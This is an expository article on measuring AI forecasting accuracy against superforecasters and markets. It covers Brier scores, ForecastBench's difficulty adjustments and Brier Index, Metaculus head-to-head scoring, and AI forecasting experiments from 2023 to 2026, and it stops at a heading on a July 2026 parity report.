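# AI forecasting accuracy as a leading indicator of judgment

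## What forecasting accuracy is supposed to reveal

Researchers use "forecasting" to mean assigning a probability to an event before its outcome is known, then checking that probability against the outcome. The US intelligence community ran large forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015, in which volunteers answered questions about wars, elections and bond yields. AI systems now enter similar contests, and in 2026 the best of them drew roughly level with elite human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems that are statistically indistinguishable from that group. In Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of professionals finished ahead of a team of AI bots by a margin well within chance.

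Some researchers care about these results mainly for what they might indicate about AI judgment, meaning the ability to reach sound conclusions and choices when evidence is incomplete and no procedure settles the answer. They worry that AI may become very good at making powerful things before it becomes much help in deciding what to do with them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) separates AI that is useful for "building" (coding, AI research, biotechnology, robotics) from AI that is useful for "understanding" (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy). It tentatively suggests that the world is safer if AI for understanding develops ahead of AI for building, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that better understanding could help people avoid.

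*Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the chief executive of the AI research-tool company Elicit, frames the same worry as a question of time. The speaker says many people in the field picture a short period, maybe six to twelve months, between AI starting to speed up AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. Reasoning tools that mature after that period would come too late for the most important decisions. If events do move that fast, the order in which capabilities arrive could matter a great deal, as Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also argues.

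It would help to know how good AI judgment is and how quickly it is improving, but most aspects of judgment are very hard to measure. Nobody can rerun a war or a merger to see how the rejected option would have turned out, and both people and language models can easily produce a fluent justification after the fact. Forecasts are an exception because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that one way to evaluate an AI system is to give it a question whose answer nobody yet knows. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger add, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, that a future outcome cannot already be in a model's training data.

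### How a forecast earns a score

A forecast needs a question whose answer can't be disputed afterward. One question on ForecastBench, the benchmark that Bastani and colleagues run, was whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before January 1, 2026. The question specifies a source, a threshold and a deadline, and its detailed rules must cover anything the main wording leaves unclear. After the deadline, someone looks up the figure and the question "resolves" to yes or no.

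Ordinary expert commentary rarely meets this standard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that a claim that something "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that a pundit who is challenged can always reply that the event almost happened or still will. This vagueness can do damage. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance," which he allegedly took to mean better odds than that (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

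Once forecasts are numbers, the usual way to grade them is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average squared error across many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Some older work adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

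Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening and a forecaster states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so overconfidence and excessive caution both worsen the score on average. With a true chance of 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 50% or 90% gives 0.25.

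The same arithmetic separates calibration from informativeness, which people often confuse. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all questions resolve to yes, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen. The last column below shows what a calibrated forecaster would score on average at each level of confidence.

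| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average for a calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A good score takes both calibration and enough knowledge to move away from 50% in the right direction. It also depends on the questions, because nobody can score near zero on events that are close to coin flips.

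### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The case for treating forecasts as evidence about judgment comes largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed about fundamentals, and he began collecting predictions that could later be checked. The resulting 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

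*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their credentials, ideology or access to classified information. Tetlock's "hedgehogs," who applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing. The "foxes," who drew on many sources and changed direction mid-argument, did modestly better than random guessing. Formal statistical models were more accurate than both groups. Tetlock has since cautioned against reading too much into the experts' failure, because the study promised them anonymity and held no open competition, so they had little reason to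 do their best.

In the intelligence community's tournaments, five research programs competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Each year it picked the top 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them to work together in elite teams. This in effect tested whether their accuracy came from luck or skill. Lucky forecasters should have slipped back toward the average the following year, but the superforecasters did not. Their fine distinctions between probabilities were also informative, since accuracy fell significantly when Mellers and colleagues rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%.

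The better forecasters in the project scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. How often forecasters updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioral predictor of accuracy. These traits are a large part of why forecasting accuracy seems to reveal judgment, since most people would want them in an adviser. But the superforecasters also received stimulating teammates and a flattering label, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how well the same people would have done without them.

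The evidence that these generalists beat experts is weaker than popular accounts often suggest. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, written for the research consultancy Arb, the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) looked for every study that made the comparison and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. They also found that the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% rests on a comparison between the analysts' internal prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's best statistical method for combining forecasts, which also drew on ordinary volunteers. When both sides used prediction markets, they performed about equally well. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*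 compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and again found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

There is solid evidence that forecasting skill exists and persists, and that credentials are a poor guide to who has it. Some people reliably forecast better than many credentialed experts, but it remains doubtful whether the best generalists beat specialists who are trying hard at the same task.

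### What judgment includes beyond forecasting

If the joint chiefs had told Kennedy that the invasion had a 30% chance of success, and the figure was right, he would have avoided one misunderstanding but still had most of the work to do. Someone had to define success, ask whether there were options besides invasion and inaction, and consider how each option would affect relations with the Soviet Union. Kennedy then had to weigh lives against strategic aims, which he could not do from a probability alone, and decide whether to order the invasion.

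Forecasting tournaments leave out most of this, because the organizers write the questions and the forecasters only fill in the numbers. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists formulating the right questions among the things the benchmark misses. The point is correct, though Good Judgment has a stake in it because it sells superforecasters' services. Harford adds that a forecasting or planning exercise can be more useful for the thinking it requires of decision makers than for the final number. He compares this to a student essay, which doesn't serve its purpose if a chatbot writes it.

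Almost every serious decision involves forecasting. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of deciding whether to make a skyscraper more resistant to earthquakes. Cost and how much safety people want both matter, but the answer depends most on how likely a major earthquake is. Good values and a well-chosen list of options cannot make up for an adviser being badly wrong about what will happen. Accurate forecasting is therefore close to a requirement for good judgment about consequences, though it is far from all that such judgment involves.

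### Three conditions for a leading indicator

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is used to predict, as building permits change before construction does. Forecasting accuracy is a leading indicator of AI judgment only if the scores measure forecasting skill, that skill tracks judgment more broadly, and the scores change early enough for people to act on them.

Scores can improve for reasons that have little to do with insight. A system that finds the current price on a betting market and repeats it will look accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of the accuracy people gained from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, meaning random scatter in their forecasts. Smaller shares came from less bias and better information. Steadiness is valuable in an adviser,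 but it is different from seeing what others miss, and software can get some of it easily by averaging many forecasts.

The link to wider judgment is the condition most open to doubt. People who forecast well also tend to be open-minded and good at general reasoning, so a high score is decent evidence of those traits. These abilities need not go together in an AI system. Developers can train directly on resolved questions, but they have no comparable answer key for, say, whether a conceptual argument clarifies an issue or merely satisfies the reader, a contrast that Forethought draws. Such training could improve forecasting without improving other kinds of judgment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how far AI's success on traditional questions carries over even to other kinds of forecasting.

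A forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030, so a running measure of accuracy tends to rely on questions that resolve within weeks or months, while many decisions about AI depend on what happens over longer periods. Scores may also level off for reasons unrelated to AI. Gardner and Tetlock argue that in politics and economics, knowing more than an attentive reader of a good newspaper adds little predictive power. If they are right, a plateau near the best human scores might reflect the unpredictability of the world, and judgment could keep improving without raising scores. Accuracy also gives no warning if it rises only once AI is already good at advising people, or after the main decisions have been made.

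Coding and mathematics are the natural comparison for forecasting because they also demand complex reasoning, but developers get a much faster and clearer signal from running a program or checking a proof than from most real-world decisions. If AI improves at forecasting about as quickly as it does at coding and mathematics, that is some evidence against the fear that the ability to build will get far ahead of the ability to judge. If forecasting lags well behind, that fear is more plausible.

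## Scoring AI and human forecasters fairly

In ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.074 (lower is better) on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.113 on the questions of this kind that it shared with the superforecasters. Its score on all the questions of this kind that it answered was 0.069, but that isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' score because it covers a much larger set (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

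The larger question set was easier. The same strategy of submitting the market price every time would have scored 0.048 on it and 0.073 on the smaller set. Many of the extra questions asked about combinations of two events, and only one of the four possible combinations can come true, so most of those answers had to be "no."

Forecasting scores can depend much more on the questions than on the forecaster. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation in performance to question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85% to the question and 0.5% to the model, though the second figure is unreliable because it comes from only seven models. People who choose their own questions can also improve their scores by picking easy ones, a problem that *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) raises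 about human forecasting sites.

The best remedy is to give everyone the same questions and compare scores question by question, so that difficulty cancels out. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, compares every new version with its current one this way. But newer models on ForecastBench have answered different questions from the set that superforecasters answered in 2024. The next best option is to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the same question. ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score is similar.

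### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Each round of ForecastBench now has 500 questions. Half are market questions, from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. One was whether the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, France, would be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts were due. A dataset question can require forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

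On market questions, ForecastBench shows most forecasters the crowd's price from ten days before forecasts are due. In the 2024 survey, people estimating the chance that a politician would blame a deepfake for losing a major election could see that the crowd put it at 29%. AI systems on the main "tournament" leaderboard can see the price too. A good score on these questions therefore means improving on the crowd's earlier estimate.

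ForecastBench also uses the market price to measure how difficult a question is. It takes the price on the day forecasts are due, computes its Brier score once the question resolves, and subtracts that from the forecaster's score, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The forum user Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that this price is ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so a forecaster who repeats the older price ends up slightly above zero, which is worse than the market.

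Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results. It uses a standard statistical method, two-way fixed effects, which treats each score as the sum of three parts:

score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + leftover error

The method finds the forecaster and question effects that best fit all the scores at once. In this invented example, two forecasters share only one question.

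| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 0.150 |
| Forecaster B | – | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 |

A leads by 0.125 on raw averages, but by only 0.05 on Question 2, which both answered. The method treats 0.05 as the true difference between them and attributes the rest of A's lead to Question 3 being harder than Question 1.

The comparison in this example depends on one shared question, but some real comparisons have none. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the two are compared through other models that share questions with each. Errors can build up across these intermediate comparisons. For market questions, the link is the market itself. If prediction markets became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, beating them would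 have become harder, and the comparison would favor the superforecasters.

The adjustment for market questions also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus finds that when the market's error rises by a given amount, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two-thirds as much. Forecasters who get hard questions therefore look better than they should, though the superforecasters' adjusted score barely changes when Dominus corrects for their mix of questions. The method is still far better than raw scores. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

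The Brier score gives little reward for foreseeing rare events, and subtracting question difficulty does not fix this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Both answered the same questions, so subtracting difficulty leaves the gap between them unchanged. Someone who wants warning of rare disasters might well prefer the forecaster who ranks lower.

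### The Brier Index and why it drifts

Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of Brier scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 0. Someone who always gives 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't scores 70, so a score of 70 does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of questions right.

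The superforecasters' market score shows how the pieces fit together. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, and Dominus recomputed the result from ForecastBench's public data and code:

1. The superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.0830.
2. The market's score on the same questions was 0.1003, so the adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
3. A negative number has no ordinary square root, so ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions in its pool, which was then 0.076935. This gives 0.059635.
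4. The index is (1 − √0.059635) × 100, or about 75.6.

Without the adjustment, the superforecasters' raw score of 0.0830 would have given an index of 71.2. The adjustment raises their index because their questions were harder than the pool's average. ForecastBench weights market and dataset results equally in the leaderboard's overall figure, so these 57 market questions together count as much as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions.

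The pool's average difficulty changes as more questions resolve, and everyone's index changes with it. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points even though they made no new forecasts and their adjusted score stayed the same.

| Market questions | April 9, 2026 | August 10–11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
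| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Comparing index scores from different dates can be badly misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April, gives the market scores as 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. In August they were 75.6 and 76.6. Converting these figures back to adjusted scores shows that the superforecasters stood still, while the leading AI system went from about 0.002 worse than the market to about 0.022 better. The index makes it look as though the superforecasters got much worse and AI hardly improved. It is fine for ranking forecasters on a single day, but adjusted scores are better for following them over time.

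Because of the square root, the same improvement in Brier score also adds more index points for an accurate forecaster than for a poor one, so a straight trend in one measure is a curve in the other. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in AI accuracy in a straight line and, from the same data, projected that AI would catch up with the superforecasters in March 2027 on Brier scores and in May 2027 on the index.

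They also had to withdraw a claim that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honesty. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected index by saying 100%. This flaw is minor in practice, because the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears by ten independent questions and ForecastBench averages over hundreds before taking the square root.

### Metaculus's peer and head-to-head scores

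Metaculus, which runs tournaments for forecasting bots, avoids most of these complications by having bots and people answer the same questions. It hires experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, as the human benchmark, and hides their forecasts from the bots. Its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bot's head-to-head score is:

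100 × ln(bot's probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pro's probability for it)

A score of zero means the two were equally accurate, and the Pro's score is the bot's with the sign reversed. Suppose a bot gives an event a 70% chance and a Pro gives it 80%.

| | Bot's probability for the outcome | Pro's probability for the outcome | Bot's head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 80% | −13.4 |
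| Event does not happen | 30% | 20% | +40.5 |

If the Pro is right that the true chance is 80%, the bot loses by an average of 2.6 points per question. But any one question moves the score by much more than that. Over 100 independent questions like this, chance would typically shift the average by up to about 4 points in either direction, so a tournament of that size could easily fail to detect the Pro's advantage. Many real questions depend on the same events, which increases the uncertainty. Metaculus's plan for these contests, *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, proposes weighting the questions to help correct for this.

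Logarithmic scores also treat rare events very differently from the Brier score. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but the logarithmic head-to-head score between them is 161 points.

With more than two forecasters, Metaculus uses a peer score, which is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else. The score therefore depends on who else enters. Suppose the event in the table happens and a third forecaster had given it 50%. The bot still scores −13.4 against the Pro but scores +33.6 against the third forecaster, so its peer score rises from −13.4 to about +10 even though its forecast hasn't changed. A bot's peer scores from two tournaments can differ just because the other forecasters were different.

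Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, not the average, because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. For the main comparison, it combines the best bots into one team and the Pro forecasters into another. It picks the bots using questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the questions used in the comparison can't affect which bots are picked.

### Which humans should AI have to beat?

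Even with a fair scoring method, someone must choose which human forecasters to compare with the AI. In the first ForecastBench round, the result depended on which human group was used. The models below had access to the market price.

| Forecast | Brier score, market questions | Brier score, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.073 | – |
| Superforecaster median | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.089 | 0.121 |
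| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.122 |

Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as the public median and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters, so someone could have truthfully reported either that AI had matched humans or that it had lost badly to them.

The superforecasters and the market were nearly tied when Karger and colleagues wrote their paper, but many of the questions were still open. The paper scored forecasts on those questions by their distance from the market's latest price, which favored the market's own earlier price. On the 57 questions that have since resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, where lower is better.

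The result can also depend on whether individuals or groups are compared. A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues objected that it compared a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, when a fair comparison would be one against one or crowd against crowd. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament could defensibly be summarized as bots losing to experts, bots tying with experts, or the best bots beating an expert. When forecasters were ranked individually on 99 shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, but two bots outscored the lowest-ranked Pro. The best bot on its own trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points. When Metaculus compared the two teams' combined forecasts, the Pros led by only 1.25 head-to-head points per question, a difference well within chance.

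### Why a median beats most of its members

Forecasters tend to make their worst mistakes on different questions. In the example below, all three events happen, and each forecaster gets one of them badly wrong.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 40% | 70% | 0.153 |
| Forecaster B | 70% | 90% | 40% | 0.153 |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 70% | 90% | 0.153 |
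| Median | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.090 |

One forecaster beats the median on each event, but it is a different person each time, so the median beats everyone over all three events. The squared error of a simple average exactly equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The average is therefore never worse than its members are on average, and it improves on them most when they disagree most. The median usually behaves similarly and is less sensitive to one extreme forecast.

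None of this helps when all the forecasters make the same mistake, and adding weak forecasters can make the results worse. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and larger teams did worse.

Averaging a crowd's forecasts can also dilute the forecast of the one member who noticed something important. Murphy ran an AI system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run found that the site used fixed map images, which are slow to update, and lowered its forecast to 28%. The other four missed this, and the five forecasts averaged 57%. The name did not appear in time.

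Discussion might have saved that insight, which is a good reason to consider an interacting team as the human baseline. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that discussing and updating are essential to superforecasting and that ForecastBench discounts them. This criticism is only partly fair, because the superforecasters had nine days and, about halfway through, could see one another's forecasts, discuss the questions and revise their answers. But questions averaged only about eight forecasts each, some had as few as three, and nobody could update after the deadline. The "superforecaster median" is therefore stronger than a typical superforecaster working alone and probably weaker than a permanent team.

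The market price is the one baseline on this list that anyone can look up for free, but it isn't automatically better than a poll of good forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets and polls were statistically tied, and that small elite crowds beat larger ones under both systems. Still, many AI systems struggle to improve on the market price. Murphy built a no-AI baseline that used market prices for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. It scored 69.9 on the Brier Index on a set of past ForecastBench questions. Murphy's AI system scored 73.3 and was the only one of four leading AI systems to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

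Paleka and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should measure a system's edge over the human crowd, since human forecasters can also see the crowd's view and try to improve on it. This is the right test for deciding whether an AI forecast is worth having when a market price is already available. But many important questions have no market. For those, the realistic alternative may be a single expert or a small team, which AI could match well before it reliably beats market prices.

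## Research experiments and ForecastBench, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, even a leading AI model could not clearly forecast better than someone who answers 50% to every question. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a public Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. The questions included whether the United Auto Workers would strike at a big Detroit carmaker before September 19, and whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, consider how often similar events had happened, and weigh reasons on both sides. For recent events, the model had little information beyond the background text Metaculus supplied with each question.

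Schoenegger and Park compared each GPT-4 forecast with the median human forecast at the end of the same day, so people gained nothing from updating later. Over the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human median scored 0.07 (lower is better). If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time (p = 0.003). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and GPT-4's small advantage over that could easily have been luck (p = 0.23). The researchers considered whether GPT-4's training had pulled its forecasts too close to 50%, but the data did not support this.

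### What news and averaging added

GPT-4's more obvious handicap was that it could not look anything up. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested how much this mattered on 914 questions from five forecasting sites. They first ran 14 models without any news. Most scored about 0.25 or worse, and the best, a newer version of GPT-4, scored 0.208 against the human crowd's 0.149. They then built a scaffold, meaning software around a model that runs searches, splits up the question and combines several forecasts. It had four steps:

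1. A model writes search queries, both for the question itself and for smaller questions that bear on it. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the state of the economy.
2. A cheaper model rates the articles for relevance, discards the poor ones and summarizes the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model.
3. The forecasting model restates the question, argues for each outcome, weighs the arguments and makes a first estimate. It then checks that estimate for overconfidence and against historical frequencies.
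4. The system collects six forecasts, three from ordinary GPT-4 and three from a specially trained version, and averages them in a way that limits the influence of extreme ones.

To make the specially trained version, the team generated about 74,000 practice forecasts with written reasoning and kept those that were more accurate than the crowd's. They excluded any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points, because keeping bold forecasts that happened to come true could have taught the model to be overconfident.

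Halawi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the best prompts, no news | 0.206 |
| The same with news | 0.186 |
| Full system, with news and special training | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from news. The full system closed about half of the gap between the best plain model and the crowd, but it was still clearly behind the crowd.

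The paper also reports that the system beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, when it forecast only under favorable conditions. The crowd's forecast had to be between 30% and 70%, the question had to be fairly new, and the search had to find at least five relevant articles. Only 22% of the forecasts met all three conditions. The crowd knew very little in these cases, and both scores are barely better than the score for always saying 50%. More usefully, mixing the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, so the system corrected some of the crowd's errors even though it was less accurate overall.

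In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined many forecasts instead of trying to improve the research behind each one. They asked 12 models, three times each, about 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and took the median answer. This "silicon crowd" scored 0.20, and the median of the human forecasters scored 0.19. The difference had a p-value of 0.85, and in the paper's subtitle the researchers write that the models "rival human crowd accuracy."

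That reading is generous. GPT-4 had also scored 0.20 in the earlier tournament, while the human score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, probably in large part because the new questions were harder. With only 31 questions, the researchers could rule out only differences larger than 0.081, about four times the gap that ForecastBench later found between superforecasters and the best AI model. It isn't clear that combining the models' forecasts helped much. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the median of all 12 models, though a gap of that size could be chance in so small a sample. The models also leaned toward "yes," with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened.

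Tetlock, one of the paper's authors, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the humans in the comparison were "educated, reasonably numerate adults" and not elite forecasters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) later found that a crowd of models fell well short of an active prediction market, where traders bet repeatedly and react to news and to one another. Its explanation for the 2024 tie is that the human forecasts were much like the models', made at about the same time by generalists who interacted little.

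### The first ForecastBench comparison

ForecastBench used a stronger human group and many more questions. In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, with each person answering a sample of them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well as the public's median but worse than the superforecasters, scoring 0.122 to their 0.096 (lower is better; p < 0.001). Claude had the better score on only 31% of the questions.

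Claude already beat the public on dataset questions, scoring 0.138 to the public's 0.153, but it trailed the superforecasters, who scored 0.118. It lost to both groups on market questions, even though it could see the market price. It did much worse without the price, scoring 0.133 instead of 0.107.

Claude's overall score was slightly worse with news articles (0.127) than without them (0.122), although Karger and colleagues used the retrieval system that had worked well for Halawi's team. On market questions, the market price may already have reflected most of what the articles contained, but that can't explain why news also failed to help on dataset questions.

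Karger and colleagues made an early attempt to predict when AI would match superforecasters. They plotted each model's accuracy against the amount of computation used to train it and extended the trend line. The line reached the superforecasters' score at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the 95% interval ran from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹, a nearly thousandfold range that made the estimate of little use for predicting a date.

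### Off-the-shelf models pass the public

By October 2025, the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd. The best model was now OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' earlier score of 0.096 was not adjusted for difficulty, so the lower figure doesn't show that they improved. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and perfect forecasts would score zero. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance between those two scores and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%.

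These were off-the-shelf models, run with a fixed prompt and no specialized scaffold. They could see the market price but had no access to news. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131 on the same adjusted scale, so the best score improved by 0.030 in the nearly two years between its release and GPT-4.5's. Bastani and colleagues estimated the overall improvement at 0.016 points a year and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

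The results for market questions were harder to interpret. GPT-4.5 was still the best model on them, although several newer models had joined the benchmark, largely because it repeated the market price. It copied the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and usually stayed within about half a percentage point of it. On ForecastBench's separate leaderboard for models that don't get the price, scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate for models that do. Models were therefore improving at forecasting these events on their own much faster than the main leaderboard suggested, though from a much lower starting level.

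### Two systems that used search

In October 2025, ForecastBench began accepting entries from outside teams, who could use any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported the first results in early 2026. Two outside entries shared second place at 0.102, ahead of the institute's own runs of GPT-5 and other general models, and the superforecasters led them by 0.017. (GPT-4.5's 0.101 in the earlier report is not a better result, because ForecastBench's estimates change as more questions resolve.)

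The two entries worked very differently. Elon Musk's company xAI gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model the question and let it search the web and the social network X, and run Python code. The entry averaged eight forecasts from the model.

The start-up Cassi built a system much closer to the 2024 one by Halawi and colleagues. Its software writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in this version), and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability. On market questions, if that probability differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and can change it. Some of Cassi's accuracy therefore came from the human crowd in those markets, as this last step improved its score by nearly 0.01, a large amount when the gap to the superforecasters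 was only 0.017.

The tie suggests that an elaborate scaffold was not essential by late 2025, since a strong model with ordinary search tools and some averaging did equally well.

The new results gave another estimate of when AI would catch up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had a score of 0.117, and the Grok preview scored 0.102 about a year later, an improvement of 0.015. At that rate, the calculation is:

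0.017 ÷ 0.015 per year ≈ 1.13 years, or a little under 14 months

If we count from October 2025, when xAI ran its system, the gap closes in late November 2026. Bastani and colleagues also projected November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The date depends heavily on the rate of progress. At 0.020 a year, the gap would have closed in about August 2026, and at 0.010 a year, it would have taken until mid-2027. When the institute published the Brier Index in March 2026, it also moved its projection to the spring of 2027.

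### The July 2026 report of parity

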